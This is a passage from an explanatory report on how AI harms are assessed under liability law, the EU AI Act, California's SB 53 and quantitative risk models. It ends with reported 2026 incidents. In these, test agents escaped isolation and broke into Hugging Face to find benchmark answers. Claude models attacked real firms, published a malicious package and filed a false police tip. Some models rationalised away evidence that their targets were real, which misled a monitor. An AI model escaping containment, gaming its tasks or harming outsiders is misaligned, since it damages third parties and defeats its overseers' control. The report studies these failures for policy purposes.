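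The EU's presumptions may not solve this, because a claimant who relies on technical complexity still has to show that a causal link is likely. A safety regulator has an easier task, because it can act on the rate of depression among all users without proving which of them became ill because of the app.

Injuries that develop slowly raise a further problem, because evidence disappears and companies close. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the directive extends the liability period to 25 years when symptoms are slow to emerge, but a software company may not survive that long.

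### When the developer cannot pay

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's report that month, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which a court still has to approve.

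Under US law, bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims share what is left after secured lenders take their part. If ten families had each won $10 million and there were no other creditors, $32 million would cover less than a third of what the company owed them. To recover the rest, they would need another defendant. In *Garcia*, the judge had allowed claims against Google to go ahead, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

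A catastrophe may cause more harm than any defendant can pay for. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* in 1986. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent any larger harm.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, and could remove the danger with a $1 billion safeguard. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion in expected damage (0.001 × $5 trillion), five times its cost. But the developer can't pay out more than it is worth, so the safeguard would save it only $50 million in expected payouts (0.001 × $50 billion). A developer that considered only its liability would not buy the safeguard.

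Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy limit. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a more ambitious solution in 2024, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money. This works only if a smaller accident comes first, and a jury would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that never happened. US courts also tend to strike down punitive damages that are many times the actual loss.

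Governments already treat nuclear power as a special case. The EU directive does not apply to nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, and US reactor operators share a compensation fund of roughly $16 billion. For other products, the directive allows but does not require EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims whose defendant is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Compensation cannot help people who have died, so for the largest risks the law has to rely mainly on prevention.

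### The five questions

1. What triggers an assessment? Under EU safety law, the sale of a consumer product does, and a death or serious injury triggers a report. Under liability law, somebody has to suffer damage and sue.

2. Who carries it out? The manufacturer assesses the product before sale, and national authorities can make their own assessment later. In a liability case a judge or jury decides, and can compel the company to hand over evidence.

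3. Whose harm counts? EU safety law protects consumers. The Product Liability Directive covers any injured human being, including bystanders, but not companies. One victim is enough under either.

4. How do assessors rate severity? Safety Gate has four levels, based largely on whether the victim recovers, and combines them with probability. Courts convert the harm into money.

5. What must follow? A manufacturer must fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous product, and must compensate its victims if they win. But a chatbot does not need a regulator's approval under the general safety rules before it goes on sale, and victims can collect no more than the defendants and their insurers are able to pay.

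## Rules and methods that link capability to harm

Capability tests alone don't show who will be hurt, and liability cases start only after someone has been hurt. The newest laws on frontier AI partly fill the gap between the two. They define risk by its effects, such as deaths, damage or violated rights, but they select models mainly by computing power, and companies comply mostly by measuring abilities. Researchers have also developed ways to estimate the harm that a given ability would cause.

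### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale to the businesses and products that depend on the model.

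A risk must meet both the capability and impact parts of this definition. A welfare office's fraud-flagging tool can harm fundamental rights, but a much weaker model would make the same kinds of mistakes, so the harm is probably not systemic.

Since effects are hard to measure before release, the law relies on a proxy. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model presumably has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

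training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Using 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations and puts the model over the threshold, though its users might hardly notice the difference. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

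In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend computing power as a first filter because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. Most of the criteria describe the model: its size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and performance on tests, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's help desk says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

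The last two criteria count users. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. The Commission also considers the number of registered end-users. These criteria make exposure part of the classification, much as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms. But a model can also affect people who do not use it. If a national welfare agency were one of a model's only 300 business customers, the model could affect millions of benefit applicants, none of whom would count as registered users.

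According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and misuse. These duties began in August 2025, with a further year for providers to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. The chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess:

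- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health. Providers decide whether their models pose these other risks and whether the risks are systemic, but they cannot drop any of the four named risks.

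For each systemic risk, the provider must write scenarios, test the model, and build a risk model that traces how an ability could lead to harm. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin that has to allow for improvements to the model after testing, tests that underestimated the model, and people who bypass the safeguards.

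At this last step, the Code requires providers to define risk tiers for the four named risks in terms of model capabilities. Adding estimates of harm is optional. A provider can therefore follow the Code's steps from capability to harm and still base its decision on a capability threshold.

### Harm minimums in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

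The definition is also limited to cases in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of such models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

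The words "single incident" in SB 53 exclude deaths that add up across separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the total would exceed 50 deaths, but SB 53 would not cover them because each suicide would be a separate incident. Product liability law could still cover each one.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same minimums for New York's RAISE Act. The version the state legislature first passed in 2025 set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

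Both minimums concern severity but don't specify how likely such an incident may be before the risk becomes unacceptable, so each developer has to decide that for itself. Anterola and colleagues add that California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for failing to meet a common standard.

### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI wrote its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The company's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher minimum of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's example doesn't mention.

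The tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework describe what a model can do. In cybersecurity and biology, the top two tiers closely match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and people monitoring it cannot reliably rule out that it is evading their control. These descriptions don't include a number of victims or a probability of harm.

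Harmful manipulation has a heading but no table of levels yet. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with this risk better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, since the harm from an influence operation depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches. But without levels, OpenAI has no tier for manipulation that could stop a release.

In addition to using the tiers, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, considers how well its safeguards work, and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. But it doesn't publish a maximum probability for an incident with 50 deaths.

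### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold, which is a limit stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, would fill this gap. For example, a threshold could be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use such a limit. A company could estimate the risk of each new model and compare it with the limit directly. Alternatively, it could use the limit to set its capability thresholds:

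1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the routes from a model's abilities to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit.

They favour the second method for now because tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk. It would also make thresholds more consistent, because a company that chooses its biology and cyber thresholds separately may unintentionally accept ten times as much risk in one as in the other.

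Somebody still has to choose the limit, and those used in other industries vary too widely to offer much guidance. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make this choice, because it means weighing deaths against benefits such as new medicines.

Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate each stage of a scenario, so that none of them controls the result. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

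### Calculating expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to make these estimates. They choose a scenario, break it into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then select tests relevant to each step, such as a set of hacking tasks, and ask experts how much a model that could pass them would change each estimate. A computer simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainty.

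The core of the calculation is a product:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If an attack needs every step to work, modellers multiply the probabilities of the steps, as in the Safety Gate method. Each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose criminals lock the files of small organisations in one country and demand a ransom. All the figures in this example are invented.

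| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 80 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Probability of then locking the important files | 25% | 40% |
| Probability that the victim has no usable backup | 40% | 40% |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4.8% |
| Successful attacks each year | 200 | 960 |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
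| Expected harm each year | $100 million | $480 million |

AI adds 760 successful attacks and $380 million in expected harm. No single input rises by more than 60%, but the combined increases multiply the harm by 4.8. A company that tested each ability separately might consider every increase tolerable.

The calculation can also help people decide where to intervene. If better backups cut the last probability from 40% to 10%, expected harm with AI would fall to $120 million, close to the level without AI. A developer looking only at its model's abilities would miss this option, because better backups don't change what the model can do.

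### An estimate for cyberattacks

Companies' thresholds are hard to compare without a common measure. Anterola and colleagues point to two models from April 2026 that were tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose, as a shared minimum, stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack at all in a standard test with a fixed computing budget.

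To show why this ability matters, they estimated how much harm a model like Mythos Preview would add under different kinds of access. They started from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the total among ten kinds of attack, then estimated how AI would change the number of attempts and the success rate for each.

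| Who can use the model | Added expected harm per year | Range if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Only vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
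| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The model starts with the same capabilities in every row. The estimates differ because of who can access it and whether they can remove its safeguards. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open online access.

These figures are illustrations, and most of the inputs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of how each kind of access affects harm, so they assumed, for instance, that letting people download a model doubles it. Their firmest conclusion is that open online access would add more than $1 billion a year, which holds across the whole range for the baseline. Newer models have overtaken Mythos Preview, so the estimate no longer describes the frontier.

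They did not produce a numerical estimate for biology. Cybercrime leaves breach reports and insurance claims, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data for calibrating a model. They also lacked a validated test that covered the whole process from planning to release.

They did not estimate harm from the automation of AI research either. They proposed a threshold based on speed, which a model crosses if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of the threshold.

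### What a total hides

Expected harm is a total, so it does not show who bears the losses. In the ransomware example, the extra $380 million might fall on three groups.

| Who bears the loss | Number | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 10 | $228 million | $22.8 million |
| Uninsured small businesses | 380 | $114 million | $300,000 |
| Patients whose clinics lose their records | 19,000 | $38 million | $2,000 |

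Insurers bear 60% of the loss but can spread it over millions of customers, whereas a loss of $300,000 could close a small business. The patients are third parties, and their $38 million is an attempt to price delayed treatment. The average of $2,000 doesn't show that a few patients miss a diagnosis and die, while most might only have to rebook an appointment.

The difference matters when a company has to choose between safeguards. Suppose one would save the insurers $60 million and another, at the same cost, would prevent all the harm to patients. The first is better if the company ranks them by expected harm. An assessor using the UN Guiding Principles would choose the second, because deaths are more severe than financial losses and are irreversible.

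A total also doesn't show whether the harm comes from many small incidents or one large one. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $380 billion disaster has the same expected harm as the 760 extra ransomware attacks, but most people would want different precautions against the two. SB 53 also treats them differently, since each ransomware attack is 2,000 times too small to meet its $1 billion minimum.

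The same is true of the $67.9 billion estimate, which is meant to support a threshold for advanced hacking. About $49.7 billion of it, or 73%, comes from criminals with fairly little skill, through crimes such as phishing and email fraud. Few of these crimes would cause losses close to $1 billion in a single incident, so comparing the yearly total with SB 53's minimum gives only a sense of scale. Anterola and colleagues make this comparison and acknowledge its limits. Most of the total also does not depend on the 32-step test, since their calculation still gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack.

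Modellers can keep some of this information by setting more than one limit. Koessler and colleagues note that many regulators limit the risk to any one person separately from the risk of an accident that kills many people. US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer could similarly set a separate limit for harm to patients, but it would first have to identify those patients, which is also how an impact-based assessment starts.

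### Objections and replies

Because accident data are so scarce, Murray and colleagues get their numbers from experts. They defend this by arguing that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where accidents are rare. The experts make estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. For each number, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

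As a check, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but only one expert took part, and spotting wrong probabilities is easier than estimating them accurately.

Experts are also scarce. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues tried using language models to simulate a panel. The simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model and the humans could make the same mistake.

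Ziosi and colleagues also warn of false precision, since numerical scores can compress uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two estimates of how often one type of advanced attack would succeed, 60% from the simulated attack and 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Anterola and colleagues describe this sevenfold gap as unresolved, but a reader who saw only the $67.9 billion total would not suspect it. Anterola and colleagues also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

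The modellers' best reply is that vague predictions are just as uncertain, but their uncertainty is harder to see. Almost any outcome fits a company's prediction that an AI model will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If the company instead predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, something in its risk model is wrong, and other people can look for the faulty input. This argument works well for cybercrime but is much weaker for pandemics, because the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a pandemic.

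Murray and colleagues also concede that their method probably underestimates total harm when rare events cause most of it, and they recommend modelling such events separately. This is a serious limitation for laws about catastrophes. They also do not claim that the method works for bias or labour-market effects. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and other human rights harms are difficult to estimate even in rough categories. A developer that relied on expected harm alone would therefore tend to neglect the fundamental rights that the EU Code requires it to consider.

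Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. That seems right for now. Even a poor estimate can show which assumption matters most, such as how well a company vets its customers, and the company can then measure it.

### The five questions

1. What triggers an assessment? Mainly the computing power used in training. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or reach.

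2. Who carries it out? The developer does, and the EU Code requires independent outside assessors under certain conditions. Researchers can build risk models of their own, but they rarely have data on customers or safeguards.

3. Whose harm counts? The EU's definition covers society as a whole, including people's fundamental rights, as long as the risk is specific to the most capable models. SB 53 counts anyone, but only in incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

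4. How do assessors rate severity? The US laws count deaths, serious injuries and dollars. The EU Code accepts either words or numbers. Expected-harm models convert every loss into one unit and add them up.

5. What must follow? Under the EU Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. In California, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. No law yet sets a maximum level of expected harm for an AI model, so a developer whose estimate came to $67.9 billion would still decide for itself whether that was too much.

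## AI agents that harmed outsiders during testing

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. In the best-documented cases the company was measuring how well a model could hack, and nobody had told the model to attack a real target. The victims had not bought the models, used them or agreed to the tests. Most of the rules described so far apply once somebody sells or uses a system, so they are hard to apply to these incidents.

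### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. To measure the models' full capabilities, it left off the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

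The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the right answer but kept working for days because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote that the break-in was unethical and refused to take part.

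Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that automated monitoring had detected it and that the company had informed the police but did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and accepted responsibility the next day, about ten days after the break-in began. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise what this meant.

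OpenAI (2026) found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident.

Hugging Face then tried to use AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Such filters are typical of the safeguards that a capability threshold triggers. In this case they hindered a defender, while the intruding agents ran without them. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its access programme for trusted defenders.

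Besides the training pause and wider monitoring described earlier, OpenAI locked away the research model, began building more isolated test environments and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for more, including $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

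### What other companies found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Claude was told in all four tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

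The three incidents disclosed in July went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
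- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to these intrusions. At that rate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect several such accidents, and any system on the internet could be a target.

| Incident | Outsiders affected | Who noticed first | Time until the victims learned whose AI it was |
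|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Hugging Face | About 10 days |
| Anthropic, from April | Three organisations | Anthropic, in July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, January | Third parties | Anthropic, in August | More than six months |
| Anthropic, 18 July | Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 81 days |

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. An assessor who relied on complaints would have missed both cases, because finding them took the developer's own records.

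In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that explanation in September, after deciding it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It concluded instead that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

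Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It later set stricter requirements for outside testing partners, added tests for this kind of recklessness and gave METR wide access to investigate.

CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's case in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

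On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The false police tip

In the fourth case in the table, which involved no hacking, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form as though it might know something about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, where it had been marked as spam and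 not forwarded to detectives. In a statement, the police said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, covers similar behaviour on other websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but said it was changing its training. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

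### Company frameworks: the test as a hazard

The frontier safety frameworks had identified the right kind of danger. Cybersecurity is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, and ExploitGym was used to measure it. But the safeguards depend on the test results, and in this case running the test caused the harm.

Testers who want to know a model's full ability remove its safeguards, let it work for a long time and give it tasks at the limit of what it can do. Each step also makes an accident more likely. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It had therefore run the models in nearly their most dangerous condition before it knew what protection they needed.

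Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A Critical rating would have required safeguards during development, but OpenAI had underestimated the model. In September, the company gave that rating to a different model, Astra.

The harm to Hugging Face was also far too small to count as severe under the framework. The framework treated the breach mainly as evidence of what the model could do, and it did not require anyone to ask beforehand whose systems an escaped agent might reach. Asking would have taken little effort, since a human assessor could have guessed, as the agents did, that Hugging Face might hold the answers because it hosts AI models and datasets. A list of organizations that might be affected would never be complete, though. Mythos 5 got into the systems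 of a security company that it was unaware of when it published its package.

Capability thresholds have even less to offer in the Philadelphia case. Almost any model that can use a browser can fill in a form.

### The EU AI Act: Article 2(8)

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and testers must still obey other EU law, such as data protection rules.

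The answer for these incidents therefore depends on what "real-world conditions" means. The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. That describes a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool much better than it describes an agent escaping from a hacking exercise. If EU law applied to the place and the company, the cases might come out like this:

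| Test | Contact with the real world | Does Article 2(8) exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Agents escaped from a simulation | Probably, at least for the research model |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Somebody left a connection open by mistake | Unclear for unreleased models, since the setting was real but nobody intended it to be |
| The UK institute's test | The testers connected the model on purpose | Unclear, since a hacking test does not check a product for its intended purpose |
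| The Philadelphia tip | The task took place on live websites | Probably not, since Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025 |

A test can fall outside the exclusion without breaking a rule. Filing a tip that ends up as spam is not a high-risk use, and it is far from a serious incident under the Act. The Act has detailed rules for testing listed high-risk systems in the real world, including a test plan and participants' informed consent. But nobody could have asked Hugging Face for consent, because the test was supposed to stay inside OpenAI.

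Deleting Article 2(8) would not bring ExploitGym under the high-risk rules either, because a hacking benchmark is not on the list of high-risk uses. The deletion would matter more for the systemic-risk rules, which already cover cyber offence and loss of control. Those rules may never apply to a research model, however capable, if the company never sells it.

The exclusion makes sense for tests that stay in the laboratory, because heavy duties on every experiment would discourage research, including the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. That reason is much weaker when an experiment harms outsiders.

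### Product law: no product on the market

The new EU Product Liability Directive comes too late for any of these incidents, but claims over a similar incident next year would face two obstacles. Only natural persons can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. OpenAI could probably prove this for its research model, so even a person who lost family photos in such a breach would struggle to get compensation.

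The second obstacle is easier to overcome when the model is already on sale. Suppose Opus 4.7 had deleted such photos during a test after its release. The owner could point out that Anthropic was selling the model. Anthropic could reply that it sells Opus 4.7 with safeguards, and that the version under test was a different product. A court would have to decide whether the product is the model alone or the whole system, including the safeguards.

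In the United States, strict product liability likewise depends on somebody selling or distributing a product. Hugging Face could sue for negligence instead, but it would have to prove carelessness. It would have some evidence, since OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and the company was not running its monitors on the tests.

The breach is close to the kind of near miss for which Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But Weil's proposal depends on a victim going to court, and *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, quotes Delangue as saying there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. A company that works with AI developers every day may also have commercial reasons not to sue one.

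### Human rights: is a company a rights-holder?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, rights-holders are people, so neither Hugging Face nor a police website qualifies. However, a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of "every natural or legal person", and companies bring claims under it, though only against states.

An assessor who follows the Guiding Principles would identify the people who were or could have been affected, not just the organisation. At the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, these are the users whose data the model downloaded. In Philadelphia, they are a murder victim's relatives, who could have waited longer for an answer if detectives had followed a false lead, and anyone that lead might have implicated. The actual impact was slight and easy to put right. But OpenAI and Anthropic caused these harms themselves, and under the Principles a company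 bears the most responsibility for harm it causes directly.

Nobody can consult every person behind a randomly selected webpage. But an assessor who started by asking who might be affected could still have excluded murder tip lines, hospital booking pages and crisis services with almost no effort.

The method is less useful to Hugging Face itself, because the company's losses were not violations of anyone's human rights. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

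### Framing or legal scope

If an assessment misses a risk, and moving a legal boundary would fix that without changing the assessment's starting point, the miss probably comes from legal scope rather than the framing.

| Regime | What it missed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Danger from the test itself, and whom the test could reach | Framing |
| Company frameworks | Harm below the minimum size | Scope |
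| EU high-risk rules | A model with no listed use | Framing |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Models that a company tests but never sells | Scope |
| Product liability law | Unsold products and injured companies | Scope |
| Human rights method | A company's own losses | Framing |

Product liability law failed most completely, but it may be the easiest to fix. It already protects bystanders, and a legislature could extend it to unreleased models and to companies without changing its basic idea.

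The frameworks' problem is harder because a developer must decide how safely to run a test before it knows the result. It has to assume a result, as OpenAI now does with its monitoring rule for models at Sol's level or above. That rule is still a capability threshold, but it applies earlier and would probably have helped with the Hugging Face breach. A similar rule at Anthropic would not have covered Haiku 4.5, which was much too weak to reach the threshold.

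### Two bills in the US Congress

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the October disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. Two proposals in Congress would handle such accidents in nearly opposite ways, but neither is law.

The AI Kill Switch Act would exclude structured testing from its reporting requirements. Safety tests are meant to make models misbehave where they can do no damage, so a duty to report every instance would overwhelm regulators and penalise the companies that test most rigorously. But the hacking incidents all began in structured tests. If the exclusion covers everything that follows from a test, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would go unreported. A better rule would exclude a test only if the model affected nothing outside the test environment.

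The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This nearly describes Hugging Face's situation. Liability would depend on what the model did and to whom, so the victim would not need to show that the model was on sale. The UK institute's accident is a harder case, because the developer would be liable for a test that someone else had designed and connected to the internet.

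Liability would give developers a reason to contain their tests. The judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the damages it owes, hardly arises when such a large company has caused so little damage. But liability depends on disclosure, because a company can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about, and neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion.

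## A personal AI agent assessed four ways

A personal AI agent acts through its user's accounts, so it can answer their email, book their appointments and spend their money. Meta and OpenAI each launched one in September 2026. These products are hard to assess because they have no fixed task and much of what they do involves people other than the user.

### Muse and dots

Meta's agent, Muse, came first. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own browser and cloud computer. It can fill in forms, send email, shop and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. The user decides which apps it can access and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as purchases, and a separate agent, Sentinel, must approve everything Muse does on the internet. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts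 in the first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

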